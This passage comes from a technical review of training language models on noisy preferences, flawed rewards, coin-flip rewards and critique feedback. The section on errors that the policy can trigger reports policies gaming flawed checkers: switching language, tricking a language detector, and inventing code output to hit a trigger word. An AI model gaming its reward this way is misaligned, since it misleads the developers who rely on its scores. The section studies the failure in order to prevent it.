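| Sigmoid loss | 1/(1 + e^z) | Random, at any rate below half | Keeps growing |

In this setting rDPO recovers the true preference and cDPO moves further away from it. But few datasets contain many labels for one pair, and a policy can memorise a single label. The cDPO loss then reaches its minimum at z = 1.39, which limits the harm from a wrong label. The rDPO loss has no lower limit, so the policy can keep reducing it by widening every gap, including those for wrongly labelled pairs.

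*CompassDPO* (2026) tested both corrections on safety preferences with up to 30% of labels reversed. Both slowed DPO's decline, but their results still dropped noticeably at the higher reversal rates. As Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, neither correction can identify which labels are wrong, because both apply the same error rate to every pair.

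Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from 2023, addresses overconfidence. DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens, if only slightly, so a policy that already fits every label keeps moving away from the reference model. IPO's loss is instead the squared distance between the gap and a target c. Random reversals shrink the learned gap by the factor J but leave the order of the two responses intact. IPO bounds the gap but not the loss, and its gradient on a pair grows with the policy's disagreement with the label, so one wrong label can have a large effect. In the 2024 work on over-optimisation without a reward model, IPO's win rates also rose and then fell.

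A symmetric loss needs no error rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals a constant K, such as the sigmoid loss in the table. If R is the average loss on correct labels, the average loss on reversed ones is K − R, so the average on the noisy data is

(1 − ε) · R + ε · (K − R) = (1 − 2ε) · R + εK.

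For any noise rate ε below one half, the reward function with the lowest loss on the clean labels also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones. As with KTO with a fixed reference point, minimizing this loss does not recover the size of the majority. Nishimori and colleagues report that the loss also made policy training more robust in experiments with language models.

The paper extends the proof to errors that are more common in one direction, and gives the example of an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over an older model. The proof doesn't cover this annotator, because it requires each error rate to stay below 50% and the annotator is wrong every time the older model gives the better answer. The annotator also produces the same labels whatever the quality of the answers, so no loss could recover that quality from the labels.

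Another group of methods estimates a separate error for each pair. Luo and colleagues give pair i a weight w between 0 and 1 and model the chance of its recorded label as

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p),

where p is the policy's own estimate that the label is right. A weight of 1 trusts the label, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, so the method changes only labels that the policy strongly contradicts. Its win rate didn't fall as the share of reversed labels rose to 30%, and it beat DPO trained on clean labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its loss gives each example its own probability of reversal and trains in the opposite direction when that exceeds one half.

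Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a reversal can be detected from one label. If a reversal is as likely as not beforehand, the best possible test of whether the label was reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|), even when the pair's true z is known. That is 27% for z = 1 and 5% for z = 3. Labels can therefore be corrected with any confidence only on lopsided pairs, whereas raters make most of their mistakes on close ones.

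### Distrusting the reward instead

Methods with a separate reward model can leave the labels unchanged and use conservative scores. Pessimism uses several reward models and gives a response the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a multiple of their variance. It assumes that the models make different errors. If three models score a strange response 2, 3 and 9, the minimum is 2, so the policy gains little from the third model's error.

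Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, with and without 25% of the labels reversed. Pessimism nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and always reduced it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same year that ensembles reduce but don't end the exploitation of reward models, because all the members share some errors. The score range that Siththaranjan and colleagues used against jailbreaks is related to this method, but it comes from a single model that estimates how much raters differ.

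InfoRM, a 2024 method by Miao and colleagues, trains the reward model to compress each response X into a summary S, and to keep in S only what helps to predict the label Y. It maximises

I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y),

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another and λ sets the strength of the compression. It assumes that the reward model goes wrong by using features that have nothing to do with the labels. In its developers' simulations, the method reduced over-optimisation compared with a standard reward model.

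A KL penalty assumes only that the reward is less reliable further from the reference model. It also explains why random errors can lower the final success rate. Gupta and Joshi note that, with a penalty, the model of Rad and colleagues settles at a point that depends on J. At the optimum, the odds of a good response are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(J/β). If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the success rate ends at 65% with perfect labels (J = 1) and at 40% with J = 0.5, however long training continues.

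El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result for GRPO and correct for it by replacing each mark with

(mark − ρ+) / J.

With ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.3, the correction changes a good mark to 1.6 and a bad one to −0.4. Good responses then average 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with perfect labels. At these rates, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 65.9% on GSM8K without the correction, 70.6% with it, and 74.3% with clean rewards.

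The correction adds no information about any response. The baseline already cancels the subtraction of ρ+, so the correction only doubles the reward, which has the same effect as halving the weight of the KL penalty. That may explain why, at milder error rates, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 71.0% with the correction but 65.7% with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but the clean run might also have gained from a larger reward.

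In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them from a fifth of the GSM8K training problems that had trusted answers. The correction then improved the Llama model by 4.5 points with one off-the-shelf reward model and 6.7 with another. The correction helps less when the errors follow the policy's own mistakes. In the experiments with wrong answer keys, no improved algorithm beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark at 50% noise.

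### What no loss can tell apart

These methods all try to cope with wrong labels or scores, but a loss can also fail when every label is right. In the earlier tax example, the answer that raters preferred for its accuracy was usually also longer. Suppose it is always longer.

1. "Prefer accurate" and "prefer long" then pick the same winner in every pair.
2. Any loss is a function of the labels and of the scores given to the labelled responses. If two reward functions give those responses the same scores, they have the same loss, whatever its formula.
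3. No loss can therefore favour one rule over the other, and more labels of the same kind don't help.
4. The rules disagree about long wrong answers and short right ones. No rater has judged such pairs, but the policy can write both kinds.

Correcting for noise doesn't help here, because the error rate is zero under either rule. The same problem arises when raters are misled. If people choose a long wrong answer over a short right one 60% of the time, they may value length, or they may value accuracy and misjudge it 60% of the time, and the labels are the same in both cases. Luo and colleagues' method has an exact version of this ambiguity, because its objective doesn't change if every label is reversed and every weight w becomes 1 − w. The method therefore has to start from an ordinary DPO fit, which amounts to assuming that most labels are right.

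One argument for loss design is that a loss can add caution or a prior belief about what people want, as well as fit labels. Pessimism, which uses the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, best supports this argument. If one model has learned to reward accuracy and another length, the lower of their scores is high only for answers that are both accurate and long. The policy won't learn to write long wrong answers, but it won't learn to write short correct ones either. This works only if the ensemble contains both rules. Models that start from the same pretrained network and train on the same labels may all learn to reward length, and then even the lowest score is high for a long wrong answer.

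The other forms of caution help less. A KL penalty restrains the move towards accuracy as much as the move towards length. Compression may even favour the wrong rule, since length takes fewer bits to represent than accuracy and predicts the labels equally well. A penalty on length does favour the right rule, but only because the designer already knew that length was the wrong rule. It can also wrongly penalise good answers when length is partly a sign of quality.

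A loss can therefore limit the damage from wrong labels, which is sometimes all a developer needs, but the loss alone can't identify whether raters meant to reward accuracy or length. That information has to come from outside the existing labels, such as from the designer's knowledge, what the network learned in pretraining, or a new label on a pair where the more accurate answer is the shorter one. Few such labels may be needed. If raters are right 84% of the time and err independently, and they prefer a short right answer to a long wrong one in all three of three comparisons, the evidence favours "accurate" over "long" by about 145 to 1.

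### Errors that the policy can trigger

When the data leave such a question open, the policy tends to resolve it in whichever way earns the most reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker exists, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Random errors at moderate rates only delayed learning.

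False negatives that followed a pattern also did little lasting harm, because the policy learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model learned to repeat English words in its response, which made the language detector misidentify the language.

False positives that the policy could trigger were much worse. One altered checker also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so almost all responses earned the same reward and accuracy stalled. Another checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to start with it and mostly kept its correct reasoning. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text and make up the output, giving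 −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

J can't predict this collapse. The altered checker accepts every correct answer, so ρ− is zero and J = 1 − ρ+ can't fall below zero. The theory of random errors therefore predicts slower learning or none, but never a loss of accuracy. The theory fails here because the errors depend on the response's content, which the policy controls. Initial error rates are also unreliable predictors. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start but training ended worse, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

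A better predictor is conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the responses containing the trigger are, according to a perfect checker. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare triggers that went with worse answers became rarer and did no harm. Computing conditional advantage requires a perfect checker, which a developer with human labels doesn't have.

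Egashira and colleagues also used the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stalled, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then gave every response the same reward, so the policy could learn only from the perfect checker's rewards.

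### When errors are harmless or even useful

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on a policy trained with exact gradients. In the simplest case, the score that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

π(y) · ( r(y) − V ),

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. If a bad response should score 0 but gets 0.3 while the average is 0.6, the error is usually harmless, because training makes the response less likely either way.

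Errors on responses that the policy rarely writes are also harmless, but only for a time. The proof guarantees that an error is harmless only if the response's probability is below a threshold, and this threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues. In the earlier example with three responses, hard optimisation raised the probability of the response with the flawed reward from 2% to 86%.

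An error can help if it lowers the reward of a mediocre response. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre response with reward 0.8 in 30% of cases and the best response, with reward 1, in 0.1%. All its other responses have reward −1. By the formula, the mediocre response's logit grows about 260 times as fast as the best one's. The policy can then stall on the mediocre response, and Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 prevents the delay.

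The tests used prompts that set two requirements for the response, such as starting with a verb. In some cases, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned only the easier requirement when it got half a point for each one met, but learned both when only responses that met both were rewarded. In other cases, half points taught it both requirements quickly and the stricter reward failed.

The classification also suggests a better test for reward models than counting how often they rank two responses wrongly. Shang and colleagues used a measure that ignores mistakes in which the worse response still scored below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and treated another reward model's judgments as correct. The new measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed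 below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

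## Can a reward with no information improve a model?

Besides the reward, a developer using reinforcement learning chooses the prompts, the number of updates and the limit on each update. These other choices may improve a model by themselves. One way to measure their contribution is to replace the reward with a coin flip, which carries no information about the response.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, which solved 49.4% of MATH-500. They then trained copies of it with GRPO on other competition problems, changing only the rule for giving a response a reward of 1:

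| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 points |
| its answer matches the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| its answer matches a wrong answer that the starting model often gives | +24.1 |
| a coin comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it marks a final answer in the requested format, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The reward for wrong answers still carries some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. Only the coin flip carries no information. The +1 and −1 rewards in the KTO experiments do, because they recorded a person's choice. A biased coin that rewarded one response in a thousand also improved the model eventually. When every response scored 0, the model did not change, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group.

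The result was narrow. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with the wrong-answer reward but not with coin flips, and Llama and OLMo models gained little from either or got worse. On AIME 2024, coin flips added 10.2 points to the specialised model's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after every model in the study was released, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that the random-reward gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

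### Why the average update is zero

If the reward R is a coin flip, it is independent of the response, and the policy gradient splits into two factors:

E[ (R − b) · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | …) ] = E[R − b] · E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | …) ].

The baseline b is the average reward, so the first factor is zero and so is the average update. If most of the responses that coin flips reward are right, most of the ones they penalise are too, so rewarding mostly right responses can't explain why coin flips help.

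With coin-flip rewards, the factor J from the theory of random errors is zero, and the theory predicts drift, as Gupta and Joshi note. Individual updates aren't zero, so the policy still moves, but in no preferred direction. Drift can therefore explain a lucky run but not a gain that recurs from run to run.

### How clipping could tilt the balance

Shao and colleagues propose that the bias comes from clipping, the limit that GRPO and PPO place on each update. The policy writes a batch of responses and then makes several updates on it, eight in this experiment. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and let A be the response's reward relative to its group. The objective for each token is

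min( ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A ),

where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. A rewarded response stops pushing a token's probability up once ρ passes 1.2, and a penalised one stops pushing it down once ρ falls below 0.8. With coin flips, rewards and penalties are equally likely for every response, which gives:

| ρ | Push from rewarded responses | Push from penalised responses | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
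| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

Clipping pulls each token back towards its old probability. But it can only push up a token that starts at 0.85, because the downward push would require a probability above 1.02, which is impossible. It can push a token that starts at 0.02 either way, since that token's probability can fall below 0.016 or rise above 0.024. Over many updates, the policy increasingly favours what it already tended to write.

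One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to write Python code, which the model couldn't run, and then predict its output. The model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Coin-flip training raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. A version of OLMo-2 wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right more often without it (40% of the time, against 21% with it), so strengthening that habit wouldn't help.

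The evidence that clipping causes the gain is weaker. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none gave a reliable improvement. Two of the three also cut the number of updates eightfold. Results from the third varied widely between runs, and some were good.

Much of the gain was also possible without training. Making the model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Adding Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised it to 68.8%, two points short of the score after coin-flip training. The original score therefore understated what the model could already do.

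### Test problems from pretraining

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set. It completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025, and the gains from coin-flip rewards were also larger on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

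Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Coin-flip rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the pretraining data, explains the result on MATH-500. But the arithmetic problems were also much harder for the model, which almost never got an exact answer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of contamination from that of the starting model's strength.

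Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall in the model by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or suppress the gains on contaminated tests by adjusting neurons there.

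Two details weaken the case that contamination is the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so they would also have counted any real improvement as a leak. They found the largest shifts on MATH-500 and on MinervaMath, a set of 272 quantitative problems. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave the same model the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it could complete only one, so MinervaMath looks almost as free of contamination as LiveMathBench.

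### Strength of the starting model

Chen, Li and colleagues challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025). In their coin-flip runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Removing it often improved accuracy, and accuracy sometimes fell with clipping on. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

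That ratio is less decisive than it looks, because with coin-flip rewards the unclipped part averages zero. The total effect of random pushes grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total effect of a constant bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore match the noise after about 290 updates, which is within the length of these runs. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

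Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit from coin-flip rewards because the coin flips do them less damage. If n of the G responses to a prompt are right, coin flips reduce the credit to the right ones by n(G − n)/G on average. For a group of 16, that is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is also all the credit that the right responses would have received from correct rewards. Coin flips therefore remove the whole signal however strong the model is, and strong models lose less only because they had less to gain. This can explain why their training curves are steadier, but not why they improve.

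Their experiments do show that the model's strength matters. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved with coin-flip rewards. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model did not gain as much, although its pretraining may also have included the test problems. Contamination alone is therefore not enough. The Llama result doesn't show that contamination is unnecessary, because the model's base and teacher also showed signs of it on MATH-500.

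Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided contamination by generating new word problems. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused data. They found three stages:

| Stage | Point in training | Starting score | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, coin flips |
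|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | After 34 billion tokens | Not stated | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Receptive | After 3,896 billion tokens, the end of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | Not stated | +26.8 |

The model can't have memorised these answers, though it may have been trained on this type of problem in mid-training. Results from the last stage are also erratic. Four of its eight coin-flip runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, which implies that the other four hardly changed on average. Across twelve mid-training versions, the mean gain from coin flips ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three of them.

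Mao and colleagues prove that the reward in these runs carried no information about correctness. Suppose two runs have the same starting model and random draws, but one has a correct answer key and the other a wrong one. If neither run uses its key during training, both produce the same responses, rewards and updates. The final policy therefore can't depend on which key was correct, and any improvement must come from the starting model, the prompts and the training procedure.

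To separate these influences, they trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same coin-flip rewards. On responses from the mid-training version, the mid-training version gained 13.7 points on average and the end-of-pretraining version gained 2.9. On responses from the end-of-pretraining version, the mid-training version gained 4.5 points and the end-of-pretraining version gained 0.6, but nearly all of the 4.5 came from one of 16 runs. The gain seems to depend on which version is trained, although the second comparison is weak evidence.

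They also replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem and write the final answer in a set format, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since the policy never practised on real questions, it may have learned mainly to apply and present what it already knew. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be this superficial.

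Their proof doesn't cover choosing the best run, because that choice uses the answer key. Picking one run out of eight uses at most three bits of information from the key, but it could be the difference between reporting a policy that hardly improved and reporting one that scored 77.5%. Similarly, a developer who trains several policies on thumbs data and releases the one that raters like best is using the raters' judgement, even if the policies learned nothing from the thumbs.

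The starting model is the best supported of the three explanations, but it accounts only for which models benefit, not for how they improve. Contamination probably inflates the gains on MATH-500. Clipping may contribute, but it can't be the only mechanism because improvements also occur without it.

### A random-label control for thumbs data

These experiments all concern problems with answer keys, but the lesson also applies to human feedback. If a policy scores better after training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the improvement may come from the information in the ratings or from the training procedure itself. A developer can test this by training a second policy in the same way on shuffled ratings. This requires no new training labels, only more computation and a fair comparison of the two policies.

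Suppose the policy trained on real ratings beats the starting model in 62% of blind comparisons, and the policy trained on shuffled ones does so in 57%. Seven of the twelve points above an even split then came without any information from the ratings. Different ways of shuffling answer different questions:

| How the developer shuffles the ratings | What survives the shuffle | What a lead for the real ratings shows |
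|---|---|---|
| Across the whole dataset | The share of thumbs-up ratings | The ratings taught something |
| Within each kind of prompt | Also, which kinds of prompt get good ratings | They taught something about answers |
| Within each kind of prompt, among answers of similar length | Also, most of any preference for length | They taught something besides length |

The control matters most for losses that train on logged answers. In KTO with equal weights, a thumbs-up raises an answer's probability as strongly as a thumbs-down lowers it. If 90% of the ratings are thumbs-up, shuffled ratings still raise the probability of the average logged answer 80% as strongly as all-positive ratings would. The policy learns to imitate the logged answers, much as in supervised fine-tuning, and may improve for that reason alone.

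A careful test with a reward model would include two separate shuffles. Shuffling the ratings before fitting the reward model produces a fixed but arbitrary scoring rule, which, unlike coin flips, the policy can learn to satisfy. Shuffling the fitted reward model's scores among responses to the same prompt is closer to the coin-flip experiments, and measures what the procedure does without a usable reward.

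One run of each kind isn't enough. If win rates across repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7, which is more than the 5-point gap in the example. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 2.5. The developer should report the average of all the runs and use prompts written after the model's pretraining. Because placeholder text in the prompt helped Qwen, the developer should also compare against the starting model with a better prompt.

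Beating the control shows only that the ratings changed the policy in a way the evaluators liked. The GPT-4o update showed that users and evaluators can share a bias, so the evaluators need time and expertise that the users who gave the ratings didn't have. For example, a tax adviser could check the figures in the tax answers.

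## Collecting richer feedback instead

No loss function can recover from a thumbs-up whether a user liked an answer because it was accurate or because it was long. A short comment such as "clear, but the deadline in the fourth sentence is wrong" resolves this ambiguity by naming the fault, locating it and showing that the user checks facts. Such natural language feedback is difficult to turn into a training signal.

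### Updating a proxy from an expert's critiques

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies the case where an expert can judge any response well but has time to judge only a few. The researchers train the policy against a proxy reward until the expert's scores for its responses start to fall. They then pause training, have the expert critique a batch of the policy's latest responses, update the proxy from those critiques, and resume training.

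They tried this in two settings. In the first, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read AI alignment research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each response and then gave a score out of 100. The proxy was the same model as the policy, prompted to grade.

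Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to find the best achievable result, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. They stopped training when the responses became too alike, by which point the average score had risen by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured methods that needed fewer expert scores by the share of this gain each one recovered.

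The first method changes only the proxy's prompt. The expert model compares ten of its own gradings with the proxy's and writes a rubric, a set of grading instructions meant to bring the proxy's scores closer to the expert's. The researchers generate many such rubrics, keep the three whose scores agree best with the expert's, and average those scores. The second method changes the proxy's weights by training it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

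| Task | How the proxy learns | Share of the gain recovered | Expert samples, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Not at all | 8% | Only those used to decide when to stop |
| Stories | New prompts | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, lighter settings | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, heaviest setting | 100% | 3 times fewer |
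| Research plans | Not at all | 39% | Only those used to decide when to stop |
| Research plans | New prompts | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the prompt used the fewest samples, but for research plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Most of those samples were used for measurement. For stories, choosing among rubrics took a pool of 800 graded responses, and checking for over-optimisation took another 100 every 50 training steps. Later rubrics added little to the first.

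Fine-tuning the proxy needs a large first batch of critiques. A small batch made the proxy agree less with the expert than it had before fine-tuning, so even the lightest setting for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. The critiques added later also mattered. When the researchers restarted the story policy from scratch, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from critiques of the starting model's stories, did not.

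Ye and Benton found that selecting which responses the expert critiques didn't improve the proxy's agreement with the expert. Picking the responses that the proxy graded least consistently, or those on which proxy and expert disagreed most, did no better than picking at random. Two rubrics written from the same ten examples differed more than the selection rules did. They tested selection only for prompts, which can absorb very few examples, so the result is only weak evidence about choosing thousands of preference pairs for a reward model.

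They also looked for a way to predict whether a proxy would be useful before training on it. Let A be a response's score minus the average score for its prompt. If a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its A under the proxy, the expert's average score changes by roughly

η · E[ A_expert · A_proxy ],

where η is the size of the update. Any positive correlation between proxy and expert should therefore improve the policy. In practice the estimate was too optimistic, and it often predicted a gain while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that failures such as incoherent or endless text arrive suddenly, which an estimate based on small steps misses. The correlation still helped to rank similar proxies, but measuring it cleanly took about a thousand expert samples.

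### What the words add to the score

The expert gave a score with every critique, so the gains might have come from the scores alone. To test this, Ye and Benton gave the story proxy a new last layer and trained it to predict the expert's score, discarding the critiques. This proxy got as many samples as the heaviest fine-tuning setting. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but within 200 steps training had over-optimised against it and the agreement was gone. The proxy trained on critiques was still usable after 800 steps.

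The scores may have carried little information despite their 100-point scale. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the stories' true quality had a standard deviation of 10 points, and both true quality and grading noise followed a bell curve, each score would carry about 1.3 bits of information about quality.

In the opposite test, the researchers showed the proxy only the expert's critique, without the score, and had it write a grading in its own words. They discarded gradings that mentioned the hint and trained the proxy on the rest. Again, the proxy learned as much as it did from critiques and scores together, and it recovered about 80% of the gain with the smallest amount of data. This is useful if the expert is a person, because people calibrate scores poorly.

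The scores-only control, however, both removes the critiques from the training data and stops the proxy from reasoning in writing before it gives a score. Testing a proxy that writes out its reasoning but learns only from scores would show which change made the proxy worse. Such a proxy might do quite well, since the GFRIEND reward model got good results by reasoning in writing and learning only from one-bit labels.

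The larger doubt is about using Claude Opus as the expert. It writes long, well-organised critiques in a style that language models read and write easily, and it never gets tired. Human critiques would probably be shorter and contradict one another more. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for a human expert, and they ran each method only once or twice on two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that critiques can make a proxy harder to exploit, but the savings in samples may not carry over to human experts.

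### Teaching the policy with text

A developer can also skip the reward and train the policy directly on textual feedback. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ALT. The policy writes responses, and a feedback provider attaches a phrase to each, such as "very toxic" or "nontoxic". The policy then trains to produce each response when the prompt begins with its phrase. In the next round, and after training, the developer puts "nontoxic" in front of every prompt.

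For GPT-2 Large, this lowered a standard toxicity score from 0.218 under PPO to 0.082. In summarizing Reddit posts, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well as one trained with PPO, using about a fifth as many prompts. But the policy wrote 96 summaries for each of those prompts, and a reward model scored them all, so the method didn't reduce the number of judgements.

The toxicity result isn't really a case of richer feedback either. The phrases were only names for five ranges of an automatic toxicity score. An earlier method, Quark, used a meaningless new token for each of the same five ranges and reached 0.148. Abadal Lloret and colleagues therefore improved the result without adding any information about the responses. The phrases probably worked better because the policy had already learned what "nontoxic" means in pretraining, whereas it had to learn the meaning of Quark's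 tokens.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote free-form critiques of the summaries, six rounds of ALT left the policy no better than the model it had started from. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, but it gave usable feedback when it had to choose among four fixed phrases about helpfulness and harm.

Newer critics are much better. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on critiques from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The policy answers, reads the critique and writes a revised answer. Rewarding both answers in the ordinary way mostly taught the policy to use critiques, which users don't supply in advance. So the researchers trained the policy to write the revised answer straight from the original prompt, with the update

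( R(y′) − b ) · ∇ log π(y′ | x),

where x is the original prompt, y′ is the revised answer and b is the average reward of the first attempts. The choice of baseline matters here. Suppose 10% of first attempts are right and the critiques make every revision right. If b were the average over the revisions, every update would be zero. With b = 0.1, each revision gets a credit of 0.9.

On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, GRPO reached 37% and this method reached 80%. A second method, which also trains the policy to predict the critique, reached 88%. The gains were smaller on MATH-500, where GRPO reached 52.6%, the first method 54.8%, and the second 56.7%.

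Song and colleagues also ran a cleaner control than Ye and Benton's. They kept the algorithm but replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. The revision method then did clearly worse on both the puzzles and the mathematics, so the content of the critiques matters. But the critic was about 30 times as large as the policy, so some of the gain may come from knowledge that the critic had and the policy lacked. The same reservation applies to *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which combines outside critiques with ideas from a whole group of attempts and reports 2.2 times the sample efficiency of training on scores alone.

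### Critiques of single steps

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation 2x + 5 = 13 to argue that step critiques can give a policy information that step scores leave out. One solution continues with 2x = 13 + 5, which moves the 5 across with the wrong sign, and another jumps straight to x = 3. A step scorer might give both steps 0.2, so the policy learns that each is bad but not what to change. A critique can distinguish the two errors, but it can also omit important information. The example critique of the second solution mentions only the missing intermediate steps, not that the right answer is 4.

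STRIDE trains a critic alongside the policy, using only final answers as supervision. The critic comments on each step and gives an overall verdict, and it earns reward when that verdict is right. When the policy fails every attempt at a problem and the critic correctly rejects a solution, the policy restarts from several points in that solution, up to the first step the critic faulted, and can see the critic's comments. The policy earns reward only for its final answer. A misleading comment that leads every restart to a wrong answer therefore produces no update, whereas a misleading step score would push the policy the wrong way.

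Zhang and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 84.6% on MATH-500, compared with 81.4% for a similar method that turns the critic's verdicts into step scores and 74.6% for GRPO. Restarting from several points without comments scored 79.1%, so part of the ten-point gain over GRPO came from the restarts.

Test problems had leaked into the pretraining data of at least one Qwen mathematics model, so the results on AIME 2025 are a useful check. The model trained with STRIDE solved seven of the 30 problems, the one trained on step scores solved six, and the one trained with GRPO solved three. Comments therefore beat scores by one problem. Training took 40 hours instead of 32 on eight graphics processors, and longer GRPO runs didn't close the gap on MATH-500.

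The method also depends on an answer key, which a tax answer or a short story doesn't have.

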